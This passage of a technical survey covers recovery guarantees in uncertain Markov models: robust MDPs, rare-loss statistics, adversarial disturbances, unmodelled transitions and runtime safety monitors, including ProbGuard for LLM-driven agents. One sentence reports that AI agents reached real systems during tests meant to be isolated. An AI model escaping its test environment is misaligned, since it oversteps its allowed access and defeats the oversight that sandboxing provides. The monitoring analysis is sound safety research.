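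This matters for repeated recovery, which requires the system to return to the safe set infinitely often. In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can find the states from which some policy makes repeated recovery certain, then maximise the probability of reaching them. Bahmani and colleagues construct an unstable model where this method fails. In their model, success is certain from only one state. The best policy for reaching that state succeeds with probability 1/3, while another policy guarantees 2/3. Nature can stop the second policy from ever reaching the state, but only by letting it succeed in another way.

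### Uncertainty that states share

Robust value iteration optimizes over the transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair. This is correct only if the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for one pair never restrict those for another. Interval MDPs are rectangular by definition. Without rectangularity, the choice of probabilities for one pair can limit the choice for others, so the step-by-step calculation is no longer valid. Suilen and colleagues report that even evaluating a given policy for discounted rewards is then NP-hard in general.

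Rectangularity can make the recovery bound too pessimistic. Suppose a recovery has a hydraulic stage followed by an electrical stage. The stages succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 on a cold day, and 0.9 and 0.6 on a warm day, so the recovery succeeds with probability 0.54 on either day. A rectangular model gives each stage the range 0.6 to 0.9, so its worst case combines cold weather in the first stage with warm weather in the second. The guaranteed probability falls to 0.36, and a plant that meets a threshold of 0.5 appears to fail it.

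If cold weather made both stages worse, 0.36 would be correct for a cold day. Rectangularity therefore makes the bound too conservative mainly when the conditions that hurt one part of a recovery help another.

A weaker assumption than full rectangularity lets actions in the same state share their uncertainty but keeps the states independent. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes nature as choosing the transition probabilities after seeing the agent's action in the fully rectangular case, and before seeing it in the weaker one. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, two actions depend on the same unknown number in opposite ways. The agent can expect a reward of 55 if nature sees the action first, and 75 if it does not. Under the weaker assumption, the best policy may have to randomise so that nature cannot prepare for a particular action.

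*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes models in which the step-by-step calculation remains valid even though some states share their uncertainty. If an engineer knows that one cause, such as temperature, affects several stages, they can also include it in the state. The model then has a cold and a warm version of each stage, and a recovery cannot switch between them partway through.

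### One unknown model or a new choice at every step

An interval for a transition probability can mean that a machine has a fixed success rate that nobody has measured precisely, or that its success rate varies from one attempt to the next. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha show in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the presence of Uncertainties* that a model with the same intervals can satisfy a PCTL formula under the first interpretation and violate it under the second.

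In the three-state model, consider the requirement "either a repair attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.6, or it fails with probability at least 0.4":

P≥0.6 [X safe] ∨ P≥0.4 [X ¬safe]

Every fixed success rate satisfies this formula, because a rate below 0.6 means a failure rate above 0.4. If the rate can differ between the two halves of the formula, a verifier has to check each half against its own worst case. The first half fails at a success rate of 0.5 and the second at 0.7, so the whole formula is false.

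A single bound on eventual return is usually the same whether the transition probabilities stay fixed or can change between visits. Suilen and colleagues cite a result that the robust values are equal when the uncertainty is rectangular and both the agent and nature use memoryless policies. In Degraded, the probabilities that are worst for the first repair attempt are also worst for every later one, so letting them change doesn't worsen the bound. With a deadline, letting them change can worsen it, because the worst successor may be a slow repair when little time remains and a risky one when there is plenty.

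An advantage of a fixed model is that the agent can learn about it. If ten repair attempts fail, repair probably works badly on this machine, and the agent should try something else. Suilen and colleagues describe multi-environment MDPs, each a finite list of possible models, one of which is true throughout. The best policy for such a list may need to remember the whole history and randomise. Deciding whether one policy can recover with certainty in every model on the list is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

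### The cost of checking

Sen and colleagues prove that checking PCTL is NP-hard for a fixed but unknown Markov chain. The problem is easier when the transition probabilities may change at every step. *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (Puggelli, Li and colleagues, 2013) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this case, for formulas without step bounds. The best earlier result placed the problem for intervals in co-NP, because it relied on listing all the extreme points. Puggelli and colleagues replace the list with a convex optimisation problem of polynomial size.

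Their method also covers uncertainty sets that are less conservative than intervals. A likelihood region, for example, contains only the distributions that make the observed frequencies sufficiently likely, so it excludes combinations in which every probability is at the least plausible end of its range. The method requires the uncertainty set to be rectangular, and any transition that is impossible in one permitted model must be impossible in all of them.

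When transition probabilities are uncertain, a deadline of k steps multiplies the running time by about k, because the worst transition matrix may differ at each step and the program has to work through every step. If the probabilities in a Markov chain are known exactly, the program can cover 1,000 steps with a small number of matrix multiplications by repeatedly squaring the transition matrix.

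The polynomial result applies to the every-policy reading. Puggelli and colleagues require a formula to hold for all policies and all choices by nature, so the policy and nature act as a single opponent. If the engineer instead wants the best policy against the worst probabilities, the problem becomes a game between the policy and nature. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies this game for discounted rewards and rectangular sets defined by linear inequalities. Deciding whether some policy meets a threshold is in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would settle a long-standing open question about parity games. A polynomial-time algorithm does exist when the discount factor is fixed.

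These games are often manageable in practice. Bahmani and colleagues tested two methods on stable interval models of a drone and a spacecraft, with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions. The first is a form of interval iteration that multiplies the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 so that they cannot get stuck. Its result never exceeds the true guaranteed probability, so any threshold it meets is safe to accept. The second method fixes nature's choices, finds the best policy against them with a linear program, and then updates nature's choices by sorting. It settled after about five rounds on a model with 1,600 states. The two methods took similar amounts of time. One of the test formulas requires repeated returns to the initial region, which is a form of recovery.

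General tools are less developed. According to the survey by Suilen and colleagues, the model checkers PRISM and Storm both supported basic checks of interval MDPs in 2024, with somewhat better modelling support in PRISM. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) also names both as implementations of robust value iteration. An engineer whose model has non-rectangular uncertainty will probably have to write a special-purpose program.

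### Where the ranges come from

Most ranges for transition probabilities come from counting observed outcomes. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) recommends interval MDPs, which use such ranges, because data can often bound probabilities that it can't determine exactly. For example, if 60 of 100 independent repair attempts succeed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

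Losses are harder to estimate because they are rare. Suppose n attempts produce no loss. If the loss rate were l, this would happen with probability (1 − l)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on l of about 3/n. At any higher loss rate, n attempts would produce at least one loss more than 95% of the time.

With a success rate of 0.6, a recovery threshold of 0.98 allows a loss rate of at most 0.0122 per attempt, so the engineer needs about 245 loss-free attempts. If the success rate might be as low as 0.5, the engineer needs about 294. If the engineer counts whole excursions instead, 150 without a loss are enough whatever the success rate, because the threshold allows a loss in at most 2% of excursions.

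| Claim to certify | Highest loss rate allowed per attempt | Loss-free attempts needed | Chance that repair, with a true loss rate of 0.01, gets that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| recovery at least 0.95 | 0.0316 | 95 | 38% |
| recovery at least 0.98 | 0.0122 | 245 | 9% |
| recovery at least 0.99 | 0.0061 | 495 | 0.7% |
| loss rate at most 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | almost 0 |

Repair meets the 0.98 threshold but would fail this test more than nine times in ten. To pass with probability 0.9, a system needs a true loss rate about 28 times lower than the rate it has to certify. An engineer can instead allow some losses and run more trials. But repair's true loss rate is so close to the limit that it would need between 6,000 and 7,000 attempts for an even chance of passing, and those attempts would wreck more than 60 machines.

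The bound also depends on the statistical method. Suilen and colleagues report that tools commonly compute probability ranges with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap between an observed frequency and the true probability. With n trials, the chance that the true probability exceeds the observed frequency by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). After 245 loss-free attempts, this gives an upper bound of 0.078 on the loss rate, over six times the bound from the direct calculation. Certifying the 0.98 threshold this way would take about 10,000 attempts. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore a poor choice for bounding rare losses, though it is reasonable for the success rate.

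When a model has many ranges, the engineer also needs more confidence in each one. If the model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and the engineer wants 95% confidence that all the ranges are correct, the union bound allows each range an error probability of 0.00005. For a loss that never occurred in n trials, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 9.9/n, so the engineer needs 3.3 times as many trials to get the same bound.

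Observing no losses also gives a probability range that starts at zero, which makes the interval model unstable. Bahmani and colleagues note that models learned from experience are naturally stable, because every transition they contain has occurred at least once. This holds only if the model leaves out transitions that never occurred, and leaving out the loss may be a serious mistake.

### Trials that nobody wants to run

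Measuring a loss rate directly requires trials that can end in loss. At a loss rate of 0.01, 245 repair attempts destroy about 2.5 machines on average. A manufacturer of cheap pumps can accept this, but the operator of a unique spacecraft cannot, and nobody should run such trials if a loss would kill people. Direct measurement is therefore least acceptable for the systems where knowing the loss rate matters most.

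Records from normal operation don't fully replace trials, because the 3/n rule is valid only if a loss would have appeared in the data, and a lost system may leave no record. Suppose a company runs 100 machines with a loss rate of 0.01 per repair and keeps logs only for those still working. About nine would survive 245 repairs, and each of their logs would seem to be enough to certify the 0.98 threshold.

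Engineers can test cheaper copies, use a simulator, or test components separately, but with each method they must argue that the results carry over to the real system. Such an argument links the uncertainty in one place to the uncertainty in another, and a rectangular model excludes these links. In a rectangular model, evidence from one state gives no information about any other, so a rover can learn whether it can escape a crater only by driving into it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow arbitrary correlations, and argue that safe exploration usually requires them. Before their rover goes down a slope, it can measure the slope from a distance and decide whether it could climb back up.

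### Using a belief instead of a range

A range does not distinguish plausible models from implausible ones, whereas a belief assigns probabilities to them, as in the definition of δ-safety. Averaging the transition probabilities reduces a belief to a single MDP, but a policy that is safe in that MDP can be unsafe under the belief. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with an example of two equally likely models.

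The three-state system can show the same effect. Suppose repair never loses the system, but engineers disagree about whether it works on this fault. In one model each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, in the other no attempt succeeds, and the two models are equally likely.

| Method | Success rate per attempt | Probability of return under repair |
|---|---|---|
| range, worst case | 0 | 0 |
| belief | 0.2 or 0, equally likely | 0.5 |
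| average model | 0.1 | 1 |

If repair does not work on this fault, every attempt fails. The average model is wrong because it treats each attempt as an independent draw between the two possibilities.

The penalty that Moldovan and Abbeel subtract in their planning method guards against this error. Let P(s′) be the uncertain probability of moving from state s to s′ under action a, and p(s′) its average under the belief. The correction term is

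σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[ min(0, P(s′) − p(s′)) ].

A planner can compute a lower bound on the probability of return by using the average model and adding a penalty as a reward at every step before the system returns. The penalty is zero if the transition probabilities are certain and negative otherwise. It offsets the error in the average model. Since the probability of return from any successor lies between 0 and 1, that error can overstate the probability of return by no more than the probability the model wrongly assigned to good successors.

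In the example, the transitions to Safe and to Degraded contribute −0.05 each, so σ = −0.1. The equation for Degraded becomes v = 0.1 + 0.9v − 0.1, which gives v = 0. This is a valid lower bound on the true value of 0.5, but no better than the worst case. Half the correction would give exactly 0.5, so the correction is twice as large as necessary, as it is in Moldovan and Abbeel's grid world. But halving it is not safe for every belief.

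The penalty is also large when the uncertainty is mild. If the loss rate is 0.01 and the success rate is either 0.55 or 0.65, the probability of return under the belief is 0.983, but the corrected model gives a lower bound of only 0.90. An engineer with a few possible models can avoid the penalty by calculating the probability of return in each and taking the weighted average.

A belief also changes with evidence. After ten failed attempts in the first example, the probability that repair works at all falls from 0.5 to just under 0.1, and a sensible policy would switch to restore. The average model gives no reason to switch, because its predicted success rate is 0.1 for every attempt.

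An engineer can also ask for a result that holds across most of the belief. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies in uncertain weather, where historical records supply a distribution over models. An engineer might then require the drone to arrive safely with probability at least 0.95 in at least 99% of weather conditions. Badings (2025) develops methods that verify such claims from sampled models, with a stated confidence and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The samples must come from the distribution the drone will face.

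An engineer who starts with a prior belief about the loss rate still needs data about rare losses. If the engineer initially considers every loss rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, certifying the 0.98 threshold still takes about 245 loss-free attempts. Starting from a belief equivalent to 200 earlier loss-free attempts on a similar machine reduces this to about 45. If the new machine differs in the part that breaks, those 200 attempts are not evidence about it, and the engineer cannot detect the mistake from the calculation.

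## Hostile disturbances and transitions missing from the model

An interval model suits an engineer who knows what can happen but not exactly how often. It gives no protection if an opponent chooses the outcomes freely, if the model leaves out something that can happen, or if a fault also disables the means of recovery. Collecting more data to narrow the probability ranges doesn't help in any of these cases.

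### Disturbances chosen by an opponent

The Bellman equations average over the possible next states because chance selects among them. If an opponent makes the selection, the average becomes a minimum:

x(s) = max over actions a of [ min over s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 of x(s′) ]

In the three-state model, this change reduces the guaranteed probability of return from 1 to 0. If the controller repairs, the opponent picks Lost. If it restores, the opponent makes every attempt fail, though each previously had a 0.1 chance of success, and the system stays in Degraded forever.

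Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) point out in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* that, in most realistic models, an opponent who can cause disturbances at will can use them to violate the specification. A positive guarantee therefore usually needs a limit on the strength or number of disturbances.

A limit on the disturbance's strength works when the controller can overpower the disturbance. In *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, Bouvier and Ornik (2022) cite as motivation a thruster fault in the Nauka module that made the International Space Station lose control of its orientation for 45 minutes. They call a system resilient if its remaining actuators can still drive it to any target state, whatever the faulty ones do. They give an exact condition for resilience in linear systems and bounds on how much slower the damaged system is.

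For example, suppose a cart moves along a line and has two motors that can push it at up to 5 and 3 metres per second, and their speeds add. With both working, it can cover 40 metres in 5 seconds. If the weaker motor pushes backward as hard as it can, the cart still arrives, but takes 20 seconds. If the stronger motor fails in this way, the cart may never arrive.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) instead limits the number of disturbances. An opponent may depart from the expected probabilities at most D times. The planner includes the number of remaining departures in the state, which gives a stochastic game it can solve by working backward from the end.

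Suppose restore is the only action in Degraded, and each departure gives one attempt a 0.03 chance of losing the system, reducing the chance of staying in Degraded by the same amount. The opponent always does best to act immediately, because the system might return before the next attempt. With d departures left, the guaranteed probability of return is v(d) = 0.1 + 0.87 · v(d − 1), where v(0) = 1.

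| Departures allowed | Guaranteed probability of return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 0.884 |
| 10 | 0.827 |
| unlimited | 0.769 |

Limiting the strength of departures matters more here than limiting their number. The guarantee is still 0.769 with unlimited weak departures, but a single departure that could send the system straight to Lost would eliminate it.

Mannor and colleagues justify the limit D with a probability calculation. If departures happen independently, with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps, their formula gives a probability of at least 0.99 that there will be at most five. This reasoning is good for random disturbances such as storms, but an attacker's moves are not independent, so a limit on an attacker has to be based on the attacker's access and resources. The method also assumes that the controller notices each departure after it happens.

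Neider and colleagues make no assumption about how often disturbances occur. They rank each state by how many disturbances the controller can survive from there, which may be a fixed number, any finite number, or infinitely many. Computing this ranking takes only polynomially more work than solving the game without disturbances.

Counting the total number of faults a system is sure to survive can underrate a system that recovers between faults. Suppose a second fault during an excursion destroys the system. If faults can come at any time, the system is sure to survive only one, even if it would survive thousands spread over several years. *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (Huang, Schewe and colleagues, 2012) therefore limits only the number of faults that come close together. A k-resilient system can recover from up to k such faults, and can do so any number of times if each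 group is followed by enough time to recover.

In one example, a 20-hour flight has a fault every 10 hours on average, and each repair takes 36 seconds. The chance of more than one fault during the flight is 59.4%, but the chance that a second one arrives during a repair is only 0.2%. The 0.2% figure depends on faults arriving independently at random, whereas an attacker who knew the repair time would cause a second fault before the first was repaired.

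### A loss the model leaves out

In the three-state model, the restore action never moves the system to Lost. Suppose this is slightly wrong, and each attempt has a 0.001 chance of ending in Lost, with the chance of staying in Degraded reduced by the same amount. The table compares the two models under a policy that always restores.

| Property | No loss | Loss probability 0.001 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
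| Probability of return | 1 | 0.990 |
| Return within 10 steps | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| 5% VaR | 29 | 31 |
| Mean steps over successful returns | 10 | 9.9 |
| Loss within 1,000 steps of operation | 0 | 0.09 |
| Almost-sure recovery | yes | no |
| Expected time of return | 10 | infinite |
| 5% CVaR | 38.4 | infinite |
| Loss under indefinite operation | 0 | 1 |

The first five properties change slightly, and the change would shrink to zero as the added probability did. The last four jump, and would jump just as far if the added probability were one in a trillion. In the altered model, each excursion under the action that looked perfectly safe ends in loss with probability 1/101, so the system is lost after 101 excursions on average, compared with 61 for repair, the risky action.

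When the set of possible transitions is correct and only their probabilities are slightly wrong, the probability of return never jumps. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves this for a broad class of requirements that includes eventual and repeated return, and for games as well as Markov chains. If no transition probability changes by more than ε, the smallest positive one is η, and the model has n states, then

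change in the probability ≤ (1 + ε/η)^(2n) − 1.

This bound proves continuity, but it rarely gives a useful margin. For example, raising repair's loss probability from 0.01 to 0.011 changes the probability of return by 0.0016, while the bound allows a change of up to 0.77.

Chatterjee also shows that the condition on transitions is necessary, using a chain with two states. In the original chain, the system stays in its first state forever. In the altered chain, it moves to the second state with probability ε at each step and then stays there. For any ε > 0, however small, the probability of eventually reaching the second state goes from 0 to 1. The jump can also favor recovery. If a state that the engineer has classified as lost has a one-in-a-million chance of return at every step, recovery from it is almost sure.

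The first row of the table shows that a new transition doesn't always cause a jump in a probability. With a loss probability of δ per attempt, the probability of return under restore is 0.1/(0.1 + δ), or roughly 1 − 10δ. The factor of 10 is the mean number of attempts, each of which is an opportunity for loss. These opportunities are few in an excursion because it soon ends, but under indefinite operation they continue forever and loss becomes certain. The expected time is infinite, as under repair, because some runs never return.

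*Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (2013) treats such relations in general by writing the probability of reaching a target as a function of the errors in the model. An engineer can use the slope of this function to find the transitions where a small error changes that probability most.

Small errors can also make verification tools unreliable, because these tools often merge states with identical behaviour to make a model smaller. Two machines that always restore are identical in the three-state model. But if one of them has a tiny chance of loss per attempt, it is certain to be lost eventually, while the other never is. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter form of equivalence that excludes such pairs. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*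 (2026) proves that two states are equivalent in this stricter sense if and only if their behaviour stays close under every small enough change to the probabilities.

*Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) offers a different test for an engineer who is sure that no transition is missing. Two states pass if they remain equivalent under every change that adds no transitions. The paper proves that states which pass for all such changes up to some fixed size, however small, also pass for such changes of any size.

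Not all methods described as robust cover missing transitions. An interval model covers one only if the engineer has listed it and given it a range. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) considers every distribution within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original. This measure of difference is infinite when a distribution allows something the original rules out, so a planner using a set of these distributions would still treat restore as harmless, however large the set is. A set based on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, can include missing transitions.

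Missing transitions also occur in practice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had reached real systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. A model that contained only the test environment would have had no state for this outcome and so could not have assigned it a probability.

### A fault that disables the recovery

Suppose the event that degrades the system also removes *restore* with probability 0.05, leaving only *repair*. The probability of return from a new excursion is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.984, or about 0.9992. Recovery is no longer certain, and the system is lost after 1,220 excursions on average. If the event could also remove *repair*, leaving only *carry on*, the average would be 20 excursions.

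Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is easy to miss because the model's fault rate and its outcomes for attempted restores can each be accurate on their own. A log of restore attempts would not reveal the problem, because it contains no attempts from the occasions when restore was unavailable.

Routine tests can miss it too. If restore is unavailable on only one ordinary day in 1,000, an engineer who assumes independence will predict a loss every 61,000 excursions, 50 times too optimistic. The relevant figure is how often restore is unavailable just after a fault. To include it in the model, the engineer can split Degraded into two states, one with restore and one without, and divide the transition from Safe between them.

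Huang and colleagues describe an aircraft computer in which several processors run the same program and use a majority vote to identify a faulty one. A free processor can then recover a damaged copy of the memory. They note that processor and memory faults usually happen together, and their model can represent this dependence. But they assume that fault detection and the recovery mechanism are reliable, and treat making them so as a separate problem. If a bug in the shared program makes most of the processors wrong in the same way, the vote will identify the healthy ones as faulty.

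### Checking the way back in unfamiliar surroundings

A controller can try to stay safe by refusing any action from which it couldn't recover. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) tests this on a four-legged robot crossing a room full of obstacles. A learned policy proposes a velocity, and a filter predicts what would happen if the robot then tried to stop. Using 120 laser distance measurements, the filter checks for collisions at 20 moments over the next 4 seconds. It also checks that the robot ends in a state from which it can stay safe. If the check fails, the filter changes the command as little as possible. "Recoverability" here means that the robot can still stop safely, not that it can return after a collision.

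The policy trains with the filter in place, so it can learn from the corrections. Training used five simulated maps. Cinun and Hu then ran 500 trials in each of three new environments: one with more obstacles, one with narrower passages, and one with new obstacle shapes and even tighter gaps.

| Method | More obstacles | Narrower passages | New shapes and tighter gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
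| best filter that checks only the present state | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| same stopping check, solved numerically | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |

The figures are the shares of trials in which the robot reached its goal. Both methods that checked the way back did much better than the other methods in the table. An earlier navigation method, SEA-Nav, came close to them in the first environment, with 93.8%, but fell to 50.6% in the second and never reached the goal in the third. SAFTER is faster than the numerical version, taking 2.5 milliseconds per decision instead of 5.7, but does not navigate consistently better. On a real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on one map and 23 of 30 on another. The best alternative succeeded in 19 on the first map, a difference too small to mean much, and 5 on the second.

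SAFTER failed in 0.3% of trials on the training maps but in 38.6% in the hardest new environment, by colliding, falling or touching a boundary wall. In another experiment, Cinun and Hu kept the filter the same during operation but replaced its true derivative with a crude approximation when training the policy. Success in the hardest environment fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. If the filter's guarantee had fully held, the filter would have prevented collisions under either policy, so much of the protection must have come from what the policy had learned.

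Cinun and Hu explain why the guarantee can fail. Their theorem covers a simplified model in continuous time, while the real filter acts ten times a second and checks the stopping path only every 0.2 seconds. The theorem also excludes moving obstacles, hidden obstacles, arbitrary sensor noise and errors in how the legs follow commands. The experiments changed only the layout of the room, so they support checking the way back in unfamiliar places but don't test what happens when the stopping manoeuvre stops working.

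### Reserving probability for unknown losses

An engineer who suspects the model is incomplete can assign some probability to unforeseen losses. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a formal version of this, the contamination model, which replaces each distribution p with (1 − R)p + Rp′, where p′ can be any distribution. In the worst case, p′ sends the system directly to Lost.

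| Reserve R per step | Return under restore | Return under repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.984 |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| 0.002 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 0.01 | 0.908 | 0.968 |

Repair becomes the better action when the reserve is above about 0.002, because restore takes about six times as long and so exposes the system to unknown dangers for longer. The case for a slow, harmless action therefore depends on the model being nearly complete, which is a strong reason to try a few values of R before relying on one.

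R is hard to choose because no one can count events that haven't happened, and a long record without losses only limits R under the conditions in that record. A constant reserve is also crude, since unknown dangers are probably more common during a fault than in normal operation. A constant risk at every step makes eventual loss certain, so the reserve is useful only for a single recovery or a fixed period.

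### Noticing that the model no longer fits

A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicts. Suppose restore wears out and its success rate falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The monitor can keep a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 0.98/0.9 after each failure and by 0.02/0.1 after each success. Each factor is the probability of that result under the worn-out model divided by its probability under the original model. If the original model is correct, the score is a non-negative martingale, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. If restore has worn out, the score reaches 1,000 after about 135 attempts on average.

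This works well if restore was faulty from the start. But the score shrinks while restore is healthy, so if the wear begins after 1,000 normal attempts, the alarm takes nearly 1,800 more attempts to sound. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which makes detection much faster, but false alarms will eventually occur.

A monitor of this kind cannot protect a single machine from a sudden, fatal transition, because the first evidence against the model is the loss itself. The operators of a fleet can learn from the first loss, since one loss during a restore refutes a model that gives it probability zero. If a fleet of 1,000 machines had settled into its normal pattern and each machine had the 0.001 chance of loss per attempt, the first loss would come after about 11 steps on average, and the operators could then change the policy for the other 999. They still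 need a safer policy to switch to, and the fault must not disable the monitor.

### Independent ways to recover

A second way to recover lowers the risk of loss, whereas a reserve or a monitor only helps the engineer learn about that risk. How much the second way helps depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose a fault disables each restore channel with probability 0.05, as above, and the system falls back on repair only if every channel is disabled. For the last column, suppose also that 0.01 of the 0.05 comes from a shared cause that disables all the channels at once.

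| Restore channels | Mean excursions before loss, independent channels | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,220 | 1,220 |
| 2 | 24,400 | 5,250 |
| 3 | 488,000 | 6,060 |

Adding channels cannot raise the mean above 6,100 while the shared cause remains. Identical backups are the cheapest to buy but the most likely to fail together, so after the second channel, the engineer should spend money on removing the shared cause rather than on a third copy. Options might include a separate power supply, different software, or operators who don't rely on the same network.

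The engineer also has to find out how large the shared cause is. Weekly tests on a healthy system cannot show this, because the shared cause is absent when they run. A better test is to create the fault on purpose, for example by cutting the main power, and check which channels still work. Where that is too dangerous, the engineer has to trace what each channel depends on and treat any common dependency as a possible shared cause.

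## Recovery bounds as checks on acting systems

An engineer can also use a recovery bound as a runtime check. Before each action, a monitor estimates the probability that the system will return to the safe set, or stay in it, if the action is taken. If this probability is below a threshold, the monitor blocks the action, replaces it or refers the decision to a person.

Suppose a monitor checks actions in the Degraded state of the three-state system, on the assumption that the system will always restore afterwards. The probability of return is then 1 for restore, 0.99 for repair and 0.95 for carry on, so a threshold of 0.985 blocks only carry on. If operators who can only repair will take over after the action, the probability for repair drops to 0.984 and the same threshold blocks it.

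### Safety and a way back

Researchers first developed such checks for robots exploring unfamiliar places. δ-safety, for instance, requires a minimum probability of getting home. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* allows a rover to visit a new place only if the place is safe, the rover can reach it from places it already accepts, and the rover can return through safe places.

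The rover's moves have known, fixed outcomes, so returning only requires finding a path. The terrain is uncertain, so the algorithm uses noisy measurements to compute a lower bound on how safe each place is, and assumes a limit on how quickly safety changes with distance. For example, if the slope at one place is at least 8 degrees below the steepest safe slope, and this margin shrinks by at most half a degree per metre, every place within 16 metres is safe. The rover then visits the most uncertain of the accepted places that might help enlarge the safe area.

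The safety and return conditions protect against different dangers. Without the return condition, the rover could enter a crater with a level floor and walls too steep to climb, and without the safety condition, its route back could cross a slope that tips it over.

The algorithm checks safety and return separately, so it needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which solves a large linear program at every step. However, it cannot represent chance outcomes, such as a wheel that slips on one slope in twenty.

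### Estimating the chance of staying safe

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, apply a probabilistic check to agents in which a large language model chooses the actions. In their main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works in four steps:

1. Record runs of the agent and reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen".
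2. Count the transitions between these simplified states and use the counts to estimate a Markov chain.
3. While the agent is running, compute the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. The PCTL query is P=? [G ¬unsafe], where "=?" requests the probability itself instead of comparing it with a bound.
4. Intervene if this probability is below a threshold θ.

A person has to define "unsafe" and choose the facts. This step is hard to automate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which language models translated ordinary-language requirements into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 25% to 34% of the time.

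In the household tests, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition that the designer considers possible, even if it never occurred. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i),

where n_ij is the number of observed moves from i to j, n_i the total number of moves from i, and k_i the number of possible successors. If the agent has left a state 30 times, never for the unsafe state, and four successors are possible, the estimated risk is 1/34, or about 3%. This keeps the model from treating an unseen danger as impossible. But the 3% reflects how much data there is rather than how dangerous the state is, and ten such steps would add up to a 26% risk.

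The query also has no time limit, so its answer is zero for an agent that runs forever with a constant risk. The estimate is therefore most useful for tasks that end, such as the recorded household runs, each of which is a single complete task. For longer operation, Wang and colleagues allow a time-limited version of the query.

ProbGuard bounds the probability of staying safe, not the probability of returning. In the three-state model, a system that always restores is certain to return to Safe after every excursion, but its probability of staying in Safe for 100 steps is 0.37. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 for this probability would stop the system. The same monitor would allow a system that leaves the safe set with probability 0.0001 per step and can never return, because its probability of staying safe for 100 steps is 0.99.

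ProbGuard's method for checking deadlines could be adapted to recovery. Some of its traffic rules require a response within a set time, for example that a car stop within 10 seconds of meeting a yellow light at a stop line. To check such a rule, Wang and colleagues add a countdown to the Markov chain and treat its expiry as a violation. An engineer could start the countdown when a system leaves the safe set and cancel it when the system returns. A query on the chain would then give the probability that no excursion exceeds its deadline. Wang and colleagues do not test this use.

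### How much data the estimate needs

Wang and colleagues also calculate how many runs would be needed to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 of its true value, with 95% confidence. The calculation gives between 185 and 1,016 runs for their driving tests and between 530 and 100,000 for the household tests.

The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario or task, to test whether the monitor was useful with little data. For a single proportion estimated from 30 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 0.25 at 95% confidence, so an estimate of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95.

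The driving figures are lower because they come with a weaker guarantee. A car in the tests stays in the same simplified state in more than 99.9% of steps, so a tiny error in the probability of leaving can greatly change the predicted risk. Using the added counts would require an impractical number of runs, so Wang and colleagues use the raw frequencies for driving, which gives probability zero to any transition that never occurred.

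Neither guarantee covers a poor choice of which facts to include in the model. If the model omits the pan's temperature, the same simplified state can represent both a harmless moment and one just before a fire, and more runs of the same kind would not correct this.

### Warning time and false alarms

The driving tests used a simulator for Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't rely on a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a violation or a collision, Wang and colleagues measured how far in advance ProbGuard raised an alarm. They also counted false alarms on runs that ended safely.

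| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

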